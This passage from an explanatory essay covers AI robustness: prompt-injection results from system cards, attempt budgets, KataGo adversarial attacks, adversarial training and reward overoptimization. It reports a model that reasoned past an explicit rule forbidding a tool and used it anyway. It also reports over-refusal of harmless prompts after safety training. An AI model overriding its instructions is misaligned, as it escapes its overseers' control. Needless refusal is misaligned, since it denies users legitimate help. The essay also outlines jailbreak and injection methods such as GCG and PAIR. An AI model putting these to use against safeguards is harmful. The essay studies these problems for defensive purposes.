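Early evidence fitted the strong claim. In 2022 a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks that larger language models do worse at. In one winning entry, models had to repeat sentences without obeying any instructions in them. Small models tended to repeat the text, while larger ones more often followed the instructions. In 2024 AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle chores such as email and bank payments, also found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack.

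Part of the AgentDojo pattern arose because weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had diverted them. Researchers later saw this "security by incompetence" in web agents. These comparisons also involved models with little or no training against injection, so they are a poor guide to current models.

### Injection results in 2026

Developers now publish injection results in *system cards*, the reports on testing that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes four tests that give the attacker very different opportunities:

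| Test | Scenarios | Attempts allowed | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 28 | Up to 15 | 1,130 fixed attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on many models |
| Coding | 40 | 200 per scenario | A program trained on these scenarios against earlier models |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 per scenario | A program tuned directly on these scenarios |
| Web browsing | 129 | 10 per scenario | Professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) |

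Gray Swan, a security firm, built its benchmark with government institutes and several AI developers. The next table shows the results for four Claude models with extended thinking and no safeguards outside the model. The Gray Swan column gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, and the other columns give the share of all attempts that succeed.

| Model | Gray Swan | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
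|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in every test, but the coding result may exaggerate the improvement. The coding attacks came from a program trained against earlier models, and the researchers did not retrain it against the new ones. In Go, an attack fitted to one version of KataGo could fail against another version that had different weaknesses. The computer-use result is better evidence because Anthropic tuned the attacker directly on the test scenarios, and the attacker's success rate still fell to less than a tenth of its earlier value.

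An average success rate of 0.54% can hide a serious weakness. In the computer-use test, it amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario, which is the rate that matters to an adversary who knows to target it.

Greater capability doesn't reliably make these models easier or harder to hijack, which fits the finding in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that a model's family and training method matter more. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5 and resisted attacks better on the Gray Swan benchmark and in computer use, but in web browsing, attacks on it succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. Anthropic reported the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark when it released Mythos 5, so a buyer who looked only at that result would not have known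 about the browsing weakness.

OpenAI's models show a clearer pattern within one generation, and it reverses the early one: the most capable variant of GPT-5.6, Sol, was the hardest to hijack. On the Gray Swan benchmark, with 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against the other two variants. But Sol barely improved on the previous model, GPT-5.5, where the rate was 20.8%. Every model faced the same fixed set of attacks, and the OpenAI models may have had extra safeguards because Anthropic tested them through public services.

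Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content.

### Why the number of attempts matters

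The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on how many times the attacker may try. The Decoder reported Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at three budgets:

| Attempts | Attacker succeeds | If every attempt had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The last column shows what the success rate would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The real figure for 100 attempts is much lower, so the model must have resisted some kinds of attack far more consistently than others. An attacker with a hundred attempts can find out which kinds work, rather than relying on luck in a single attempt.

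The setting affects an attacker's success as much as the number of attempts does. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with thinking on and no safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

Comparing figures from different system cards can also suggest a false trend. Coding attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded, but in a later card they succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7% of attempts when the model used thinking and 17% when it didn't. Opus 4.8 may have been easier to hijack, or Anthropic may have used a stronger attacker and harder scenarios. Attacking both models with the same method, adapted to each, would show whether Opus 4.8 is easier to hijack.

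Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get such favourable conditions. They usually can't practise on the exact deployment they want to attack, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an instruction planted on a public web page can reach a very large number of agents, so even a low success rate may produce many successes.

### Can a model think its way out?

*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can have them use more computation on those steps. As with giving a Go program more visits, the system does more computation for each decision while its parameters stay the same. Varying the computation is therefore a much cleaner test than comparing two generations of models.

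Zaremba and colleagues varied the thinking time of two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them to resist the attacks. In one set of tests, the models had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the models give one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

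One attack showed the model examples in which a model gave the answer the attacker wanted. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of them, the attacker's success rate fell toward zero as the model spent longer thinking. The result was similar for the doctored web pages, where the attacker varied the number of planted instructions. With longer thinking, the success rate fell to zero in most settings.

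Attack success did not always fall steadily as the model thought more. When the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer times seven, the attack failed at the lowest levels of thinking, worked better with a little more, and then failed again. The researchers think the model at first had too little time to follow the attacker's pattern. Anyone who compared only the two lowest levels would have concluded that thinking makes models easier to manipulate.

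The example-based attack was the same at every level, so these results alone leave open whether a refitted attack would recover. The researchers also used adaptive attackers, including a program that learned from its failures over as many as 25 attempts, and 40 human red-teamers who attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was thinking:

| Thinking level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
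|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks developed at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level of thinking as at the lowest, but they still found 20 successful prompts at every level. More thinking made the model harder to manipulate but did not make it safe, and more search had a similar effect on KataGo.

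### Where more thinking did not help

Thinking longer did little to protect the model when the attacking program could rewrite harmful requests. The program succeeded within a few attempts at every thinking level. It usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which left a general question that the model's rules might allow it to answer.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the rules the model follows and the standard the automatic grader applies, not to a failure of robustness. That is plausible, since even human judges often disagreed about whether such answers broke the rules. Even if they are right, users of the model still have a problem, because more thinking can help a model apply a clear rule but can't fill a gap in the rule itself. Similarly, more solving could not help a poker program distinguish between hands that its simplified game treated as the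 same.

Attackers can also target a model's thinking. One prompt made o1-mini spend less effort on reasoning, which left it more vulnerable, although the same prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Other attacks sent the models into long, unproductive loops. At all but the lowest thinking level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had thought longest than in typical cases. The extra thinking may not have caused the failures, because a more confusing attack could cause both.

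An attacker with access to the model's parameters can insert numbers, rather than words, directly into the model's representation of the text and adjust them until the attack works. With no limit on those numbers, the attack succeeded almost every time. Users of a commercial model do not have this access, so the attack falls outside targeted manipulation, but its success shows that thinking did not remove the underlying weakness.

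Newer models complicate the picture. Anthropic ran its three agent tests with thinking on and off, again without outside safeguards. Each cell gives the attacker's success rate with thinking first and without it second:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% / 17.44% | 0.31% / 0.29% | 0.56% / 0.41% |
| Computer use | 7.14% / 6.21% | 2.25% / 6.04% | 0.54% / 0.39% |
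| Web browsing | 31.5% / 17.8% | 0.93% / 1.01% | 3.70% / 4.30% |

For Opus 4.8, thinking cut successful attacks by more than half in coding but nearly doubled them in web browsing. It clearly helped Sonnet 5 in computer use, and the other differences were small. Hoang and colleagues also found that the effect varied by model. In their attack on safety judgement, reasoning almost completely protected GPT-OSS-20B but made Qwen 3.6 35B much easier to manipulate.

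These results limit OpenAI's finding without contradicting it. OpenAI varied the amount of thinking, while Anthropic only switched it on or off. The planted instructions in OpenAI's web test were also simple demands for a single word, whereas the professional red-teamers in Anthropic's browsing test may have written attacks that gave a model something to reason about.

A model can reason its way into breaking a rule. During Anthropic's internal use of Opus 5, the model's instructions forbade it to fetch web pages with a certain tool. The model wrote in its reasoning that the rule was unambiguous, then argued that such a reading would be absurd and used the tool anyway. No attacker was involved, but an attacker could supply a similar argument.

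### Four things that change at once

Developers usually change size, reasoning, obedience and security training together from one model generation to the next. Each can affect a model's vulnerability to planted instructions differently, so comparing generations shows only their combined effect.

Size alone has no dependable effect. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Howe and colleagues, who found that larger models without specific defensive training were modestly but not reliably more robust on most tasks. They also cite Ren and colleagues, who found that models trained with more computing power did worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Reasoning can help or hurt, as Opus 4.8 shows.

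Greater obedience is the change that matters most for the strong claim, but a model can become more willing to obey its user without becoming more willing to obey a stranger. In coding and computer-use tests without safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, yet it matched or beat Opus 5 on the injection tests. Anthropic does warn that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic reported the opposite change in refusals for Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also resisted injection better. A model's willingness to do what its user asks therefore does little to predict whether it will follow instructions planted in a web page.

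Specific *security training* could explain much of the recent improvement. Anthropic calls preventing injection one of its highest priorities, and it keeps the 129 browsing scenarios out of training so that they remain a fair test. If such training teaches a model to distrust instructions in outside material, it lowers the first factor in the formula directly. A made-up example shows how this could hide a harmful effect of obedience:

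| Model | Accepts planted instructions | Carries out those it accepts | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Newer model | 1% | 95% | 0.95% |
| Newer model without the security training | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

The third row, which outsiders rarely get to test, shows that the rest of the training had made the model easier to hijack. Someone who compared only the first two rows would conclude that progress had made models much harder to hijack. The reverse mistake is possible when a newer model is more capable but received no better security training, because its higher hijacking rate may come entirely from completing tasks that the older model would have botched.

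Safeguards outside the model can make the comparison even less informative. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights an attack success rate of zero across 129 browsing scenarios, but that figure applies only with Anthropic's "auto mode" on, which checks incoming material for planted instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Without it, 3.70% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with thinking on. Auto mode also cut the rate for the much weaker Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts, with no change to the model. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

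To isolate the effect of obedience, a researcher would have to save versions of one model after increasing amounts of training to follow instructions, and run the same kind of fair test on each. Every version would need to have the same security training and thinking budget, and to run without outside safeguards.

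## What changes when resisting attack is part of the specification?

Developers can make resistance to attack part of the specification through *adversarial training*. They search for inputs that make a system fail, train the system to handle them, and then search again.

This only approximates the minimax policy, which no opponent can exploit, because developers can train only against attacks they have found. If $K$ is the set of known attacks, training raises the score against the worst of those:

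$$J_K(\pi) = \min_{\mu \in K} u(\pi,\mu) \;\ge\; J(\pi)$$

The best attack may lie outside $K$, so the score against known attacks can be much higher than $J(\pi)$, the score against the worst opponent of all.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how adversarial training can fail. Suppose a policy always plays paper. Its developers notice that it loses to scissors and train it until it always plays rock. An adversary then switches to paper. If the developers train only against the newest attack, the policy is back to always playing paper after three rounds. If they keep all three attacks in the training set, the best policy plays each option a third of the time, and no opponent can exploit it. Adversarial training therefore needs either a set of attacks that covers all the ways a system can fail, or a system that generalizes from the attacks it was trained on.

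Go should be one of the easiest domains in which to make an AI system resist attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the programs are already far better than any human and that an adversary can only choose among legal moves. Because the game is zero-sum, resisting attack need not conflict with playing well. The first weakness to fix, that the programs misjudge rings of stones, is also simple enough to explain to a novice.

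### Teaching KataGo about rings

In December 2022, David Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-made positions based on the ring attack. Go players online then found other rings that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

The retrained networks defended well against the original adversary. But when researchers adapted that adversary to a network from May 2023, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

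Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks that had received more than twice as much of this training. An adapted ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network. Wu added positions from the new attacks to the training data in February 2024, and the researchers adapted the adversary again. The adversary then won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network by using a longer and larger ring. A human expert could carry out these attacks too.

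The rise from 47% to 65% does not show that the extra training weakened KataGo, because the adversaries had different budgets.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a March 2026 interview, Wu explains why the network does not learn a general rule from examples of rings. A group of stones is safe if it surrounds two *eyes*, empty spaces that the opponent cannot fill. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is normally false and will not protect the group. But in a group that loops back on itself, two eyes that look false by this test can both be real.

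People usually understand the exception after a few examples. The network seems to need examples of many different combinations of ring size, eyes, liberties and neighbouring groups, and there are far too many to cover. Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them.

### A gift of two stones

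Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned to win 91% of games at 512 visits, where KataGo is superhuman, using 6% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The new attack gets KataGo to give away two stones. The adversary captures them with a single stone, and KataGo is relying on capturing that stone in return. But doing so would recreate an earlier board position, which Go's *superko* rule forbids to prevent endless loops. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a marker for each move the rule forbids. Giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

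Wu found that the network's outputs did not change when he changed the superko rule, so the network apparently had not learned that the rule mattered there. The same shape appears fairly often in ordinary games, but usually after a different order of moves that makes it harmless. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is safe and overgeneralized. This fits the theory that training corrects only the errors that come up during training, since the version of the superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions.

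The gift attack exploits a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring mistake. As KataGo's visits increased, the gift attack weakened sooner than the ring attacks did. But a year of training on rings had given KataGo no protection against the gift attack, which works in a completely different way.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

One round of training against known attacks might be too little, so Tseng and colleagues ran nine, starting from the original KataGo network and the original ring adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The method needed no hand-made positions, and the researchers were willing to lose some ordinary playing strength to gain robustness.

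Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the older adversaries, because games against them were still in its training data. The rounds did not cycle as they would in the rock-paper-scissors example. But KataGo rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though its opponents were very weak players.

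The last adversary, trained with 26% as much compute as KataGo, still won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. The original adversary had won far more often with about half that share of compute, so the nine rounds made KataGo considerably harder to beat but did not make it safe.

A better test is an adversary that took no part in those rounds. Tseng and colleagues trained one from the early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack, and it still developed one. After using less than 5% of KataGo's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The researchers' web page *Iterated adversarial training* reports that another new adversary won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

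How much the defence helped therefore depends on how long KataGo searches. At 256 visits, the first of these new adversaries won most of its games after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, its win rate stayed low however long it trained. Someone who runs KataGo with little search would have gained almost nothing from the nine rounds.

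All the adversaries in the nine rounds used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position, and especially the small group inside it. People find these variations equally easy to handle, and some can barely tell them apart. Learning to handle one variation did not reliably help KataGo with the next. Wu points out that an adversary gains little from exploring further once it finds a ring that works, so each one probably finds one or two weaknesses and leaves many others undiscovered.

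### Changing the network

If the weakness comes from the way the network processes the board, more examples may not fix it. Wu traced the ring mistake to layers that pass information mainly between neighbouring points. Each layer of a *vision transformer*, by contrast, can combine information from anywhere on the board.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer entirely through self-play, which took 563 GPU-days. They estimate it matches top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A refitted ring attack still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

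This result counts against the idea that local processing alone causes the mistake. The researchers suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against its equal gains little from exploring rings. They could not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

A later experiment suggests that the choice of network does matter somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two designs by alternating transformer layers with layers like KataGo's. They trained the mixed network and an ordinary one on a million games between strong human players. Both then played the original adversary in 30 games from each of 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The ordinary network lost 70% of these games and the mixed one 24%. The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary play.

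But Ju and colleagues used the original adversary without refitting it. The retrained KataGo had also done well against that adversary until researchers refitted the adversary. The mixed network may misjudge other rings that the old adversary cannot build.

AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a 2026 announcement from a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo's strongest network is now a transformer and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is an improvement in ordinary play, but strength in ordinary play has been a poor guide to how KataGo does against an adversary retrained to beat it.

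### What does each side get for its computing power?

The Go experiments compare a few attacks with a few defences. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how the balance between attack and defence changes in language models as both sides use more compute. The largest model they tested was about 1,500 times the size of the smallest.

Most of the models were classifiers that choose between two answers, such as whether or not an email is spam. This makes a successful attack easy to define as one that changes the model's classification of a message from correct to wrong. Counting only messages that the model first got right keeps a weak model's ordinary mistakes out of the results.

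The main attack, called GCG, adds ten *tokens* (words or pieces of words) to the end of a message. It starts with arbitrary tokens and uses the model's parameters to identify replacements that would push the model toward the wrong answer. It then tests the most promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats. The result usually looks like gibberish. An attacker needs access to the parameters to run this search, but can submit the finished text through any ordinary input channel.

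To defend the model, Howe and colleagues attacked a random selection of training messages, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary messages. They repeated this for many rounds and saved a checkpoint after each one. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary messages usually stayed the same or improved. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which is unavoidable in some mathematical models, hardly appeared.

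The researchers then calculated how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On a chart where each step along either axis multiplies the compute by the same factor, the results lie roughly on a straight line. That corresponds to

$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

where $D$ is the defender's compute, $A$ is the attacker's, $s$ is the slope of the line, and $k$ sets its height. If $s$ were 1, an attacker would have to double their compute whenever the defender did. For every model size in the study, $s$ was below 1, so the attacker could keep up by spending less than twice as much. If both sides doubled their compute, the attack succeeded more often.

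A slope of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, shows how quickly this adds up:

| Defender's compute | Attacker's compute, smaller model ($k=1$) | Attacker's compute, larger model ($k=20$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 200 |
| 400 | 20 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 |

The defender has to use a hundred times as much compute to make an attack require ten times as much. A defender could still have the advantage with a larger model, as the last column shows. The slope is the same, but the larger model is much harder to attack from the start, so attacking takes more compute than defending until the defender's compute reaches 400.

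Howe and colleagues did find that the balance of compute shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If that continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This projection goes beyond the sizes they tested, and the chart behind it covers one family of models and one task, detecting spam. The defender's compute also includes only the adversarial training, not the much larger amount needed to build a bigger model. On the other hand, the defender does the adversarial training once, while this attack has to start a new search for every message.

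Without adversarial training, increasing a model's size improved its resistance to attack less reliably. On the spam task, for example, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about 50 times smaller.

### When the attack changes

The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. How much protection remained depended on how different the new attack was:

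| New attack | Did the protection carry over? |
|---|---|
| A weaker method that also adds text at the end | Yes, at every model size |
| GCG with its text inserted 90% of the way through the message | Mostly for large models, less for small ones |
| GCG with its text at the beginning | Not reliably at any size |

Moving the same kind of gibberish from the end of a message to the beginning defeated much of the defence. A person who had learned to ignore meaningless text at the end would probably ignore it at the beginning too. The models had apparently learned something narrower, much as KataGo learned to handle particular rings. Larger models generalized further, which is some reason for optimism, but their protection was also limited.

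Training on a weak attack was a poor substitute for training on a strong one. Howe and colleagues trained models against random tokens and then attacked them with GCG. The training gave small models a little protection, lowering the attack's success rate from above 95% to below 75%, and gave larger models less.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

Chat assistants are harder to defend than classifiers because they have to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models at the same time, one to attack and the other to defend.

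The attacker receives a request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender answers the rewritten version, and a third model judges pairs of answers. If the original request was harmless, the defender earns credit for the more helpful answer, so a defender that refused everything would lose on these requests. If the original was harmful, the defender earns credit for the answer that better steers the user toward safe, related information. The attacker earns credit for the reverse, so it tries to make harmful requests look harmless and vice versa.

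Paulus and colleagues deliberately made the game non-zero-sum. If the attacker were rewarded for anything that lowered the defender's score, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal. The researchers thought this would make the attacker's task too easy and leave the defender without useful practice. They also kept the attacker and defender as separate models, because a model that has learned to write harmful attacks is unsafe.

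They trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B this way, for at most 48 hours on 16 graphics processors, and ran automated attacks directly on each version. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, use another language model to write readable prompts and improve them after seeing the victim's replies. The table shows how often each attack obtained a harmful answer:

| Attack | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
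|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| The attacker from the game, ten attempts | 55.6% | 11.3% | 34.4% | 9.7% |

These results are much stronger evidence than a test with old prompts, because the attacks adapted to each version. The defence was weakest against GCG, which, unlike the attacker in the game, does not write readable text. The protection also varied between models. Against a fixed collection of public jailbreak prompts known as "Do Anything Now", the same training cut the success rate from 36% to 10% on Qwen, but only from 49% to 42% on Llama.

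Letting the attacker learn during training helped, but most of the improvement came from training against a fixed attacker. On WildJailbreak, another set of adversarial prompts, Qwen originally gave harmful answers 69.6% of the time. Training against a fixed attacker cut this to 16.6%, and letting the attacker learn cut it to 8.5%. The judge's scoring method mattered more than whether the attacker learned. When the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, the rate was 30.8%, which Paulus and colleagues attribute to the models exploiting errors in the scores. Adding resistance to the specification does not remove the proxy problem, because developers still have to measure that resistance.

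### What the added safety costs

The models kept most of their usefulness. Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge stayed at 71.8%, and Llama's fell from 69.3% to 69.1%. Another model rated both models' answers to difficult user requests higher than before.

The clearest drawback was that the models refused more harmless requests. Some of the test prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a process on a computer. On one set of harmless prompts, Qwen's compliance rate fell from 100% to 94.4%, and Llama's fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. On a second set, Llama's rose slightly, from 84.4% to 88.0%, so it had not become more likely to refuse every kind of harmless request.

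This makes the result for Llama harder to interpret, because some of its lower attack success rate may come from a greater readiness to refuse anything that resembles an attack. A model can become more resistant without this side effect, since Qwen's resistance improved about as much and it still answered nearly all the harmless prompts.

### Can defenders run out of attacks to fix?

In all these experiments, developers could stop a particular attack fairly easily once they knew about it. One of the new adversaries in the Go study started its games by passing, and changing a single KataGo setting defeated it. Finding attacks takes more resources than stopping them. Over the nine rounds of Go training, searching for new attacks used 18 times as much compute as training to defend against them.

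Outsiders have to search for attacks too, and after adversarial training that search usually takes longer or produces a less reliable attack. But an outsider needs only one attack that works, while the developer has to keep searching for any that remain. Faster ways of finding attacks would therefore help developers train against more of them, though outsiders could use the same methods.

Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that some harmful prompt will get past any finite set of safeguards, so developers can never finish adding them. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

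The proof does not fully support that conclusion. It concerns statements of the form "no program shorter than a certain length can produce this prompt", and shows that no checker can verify all the true ones. But a filter can block a prompt without verifying such a statement. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt would stop every attack, though it would be useless. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a useful filter could stop every attack. The proof also gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works. Vassilev advises developers to keep looking for new attacks and update their safeguards as they find them, and this advice does not depend on the theorem.

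Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways to do better than adding one attack at a time. A program could train against a varied population of opponents, which might discover strategies like the ring attack without anyone looking for them. Or a system could keep learning after release, so that an adversary would have to practise against a changing system rather than a fixed copy.

In poker, training against the best response cut exploitability by more than two thirds, but nobody can compute the best response in Go or in conversation. Contrary to the strong claim, adversarial training has made Go programs and language models harder to exploit, but it has only partly protected them against attacks that developers did not find.

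## Should the risk of manipulation limit how hard systems are optimized?

A developer who fears that heavy optimization will make a system easy to manipulate can restrain the optimization by stopping training earlier, keeping the system close to its starting model, or having it choose good actions instead of the highest-scoring ones. The alternative is to correct the specification and keep optimizing, for example by adding attacks to training or penalizing agreement with false beliefs. Restraint is attractive because it can work even if nobody knows what is wrong with the specification.

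### Stopping at the peak

The usual argument for stopping early goes back to the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which quality rose and then fell as pressure on a reward model grew. The language models they used are long obsolete, but researchers still build on the curves they fitted. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $R$ the gain in true quality. Then

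$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. (The two methods have different coefficients.) With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-N sampling gives:

| Samples $N$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
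| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$, so halving $b$ doubles the best achievable gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so a better specification can be optimized harder before the gain starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

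In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping early. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, quality was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. A model with five times as many parameters reached peak quality at almost the same KL divergence, so it did not exploit the reward model sooner.

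Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but they can overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods well. However, answer quality does not always rise and then fall with more optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring one never does harm.

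These curves all measure answer quality, not resistance to attack, and the two may peak at different times. Poker programs became more exploitable while still improving at the simplified game they trained on. A developer who stops optimizing a language model when its answers are best may therefore stop too late to protect it from manipulation, or too early to get the full benefit of its safety training.

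### How much pressure can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the reward model reduced overoptimization, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model each possible answer's true quality as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If people have compared $M$ pairs of answers, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, then tuning with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can improve average quality by at most

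$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further optimization. With $p = 0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 7.6 nats. A million comparisons raise it to 9.9 nats, but the largest possible gain rises by only 14%. Under best-of-N sampling, 2.3 extra nats require about ten times as many samples, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

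Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the prediction closely matched the best quality they could reach. But the preferences came from a large reward model, and the researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one. It is not yet known whether the formula holds for human raters and full training runs.

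A developer can also look for the peak directly by tracking a score that isn't used in training. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that halts a training run when independent test scores indicate overoptimization. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing, and it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. To use this method against manipulation, the developer would need to refit an attack at each checkpoint and track how well it succeeds, which takes far more compute than running a fixed test.

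### A small average change can hide a large one

A limit on KL divergence restricts how much a model changes on average over its prompts, so it can permit a drastic change on a few of them. Suppose that tuning affects only one prompt in a thousand, and on those prompts makes the model certain to give a harmful answer that it used to give 1% of the time. The KL divergence on those prompts is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.0046 nats. Almost any limit would allow that average, even though an adversary who finds one of the affected prompts will get the harmful answer every time.

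Wahi makes the related point that distance from the starting model cannot rank systems by how vulnerable they are. A small change can concentrate on a scoring error that the starting model could already reach, while a large change can go in a direction where the score is accurate. In one example, a revised prompt imitated an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the system more precise at identifying defects.

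Rare but very large errors in the reward cause a similar problem. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives 1,000 points to an answer that the starting model produces once in a million tries. If the tuned model gives this answer 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 10 points, while its KL divergence from the starting model is less than 0.1 nats. The other 99% of its answers are no better than before. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when such errors are common enough, a model under a KL penalty can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no gain in true quality. If very large errors are rare enough and unrelated to quality, the penalty works as intended.

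### Choosing from the top fraction

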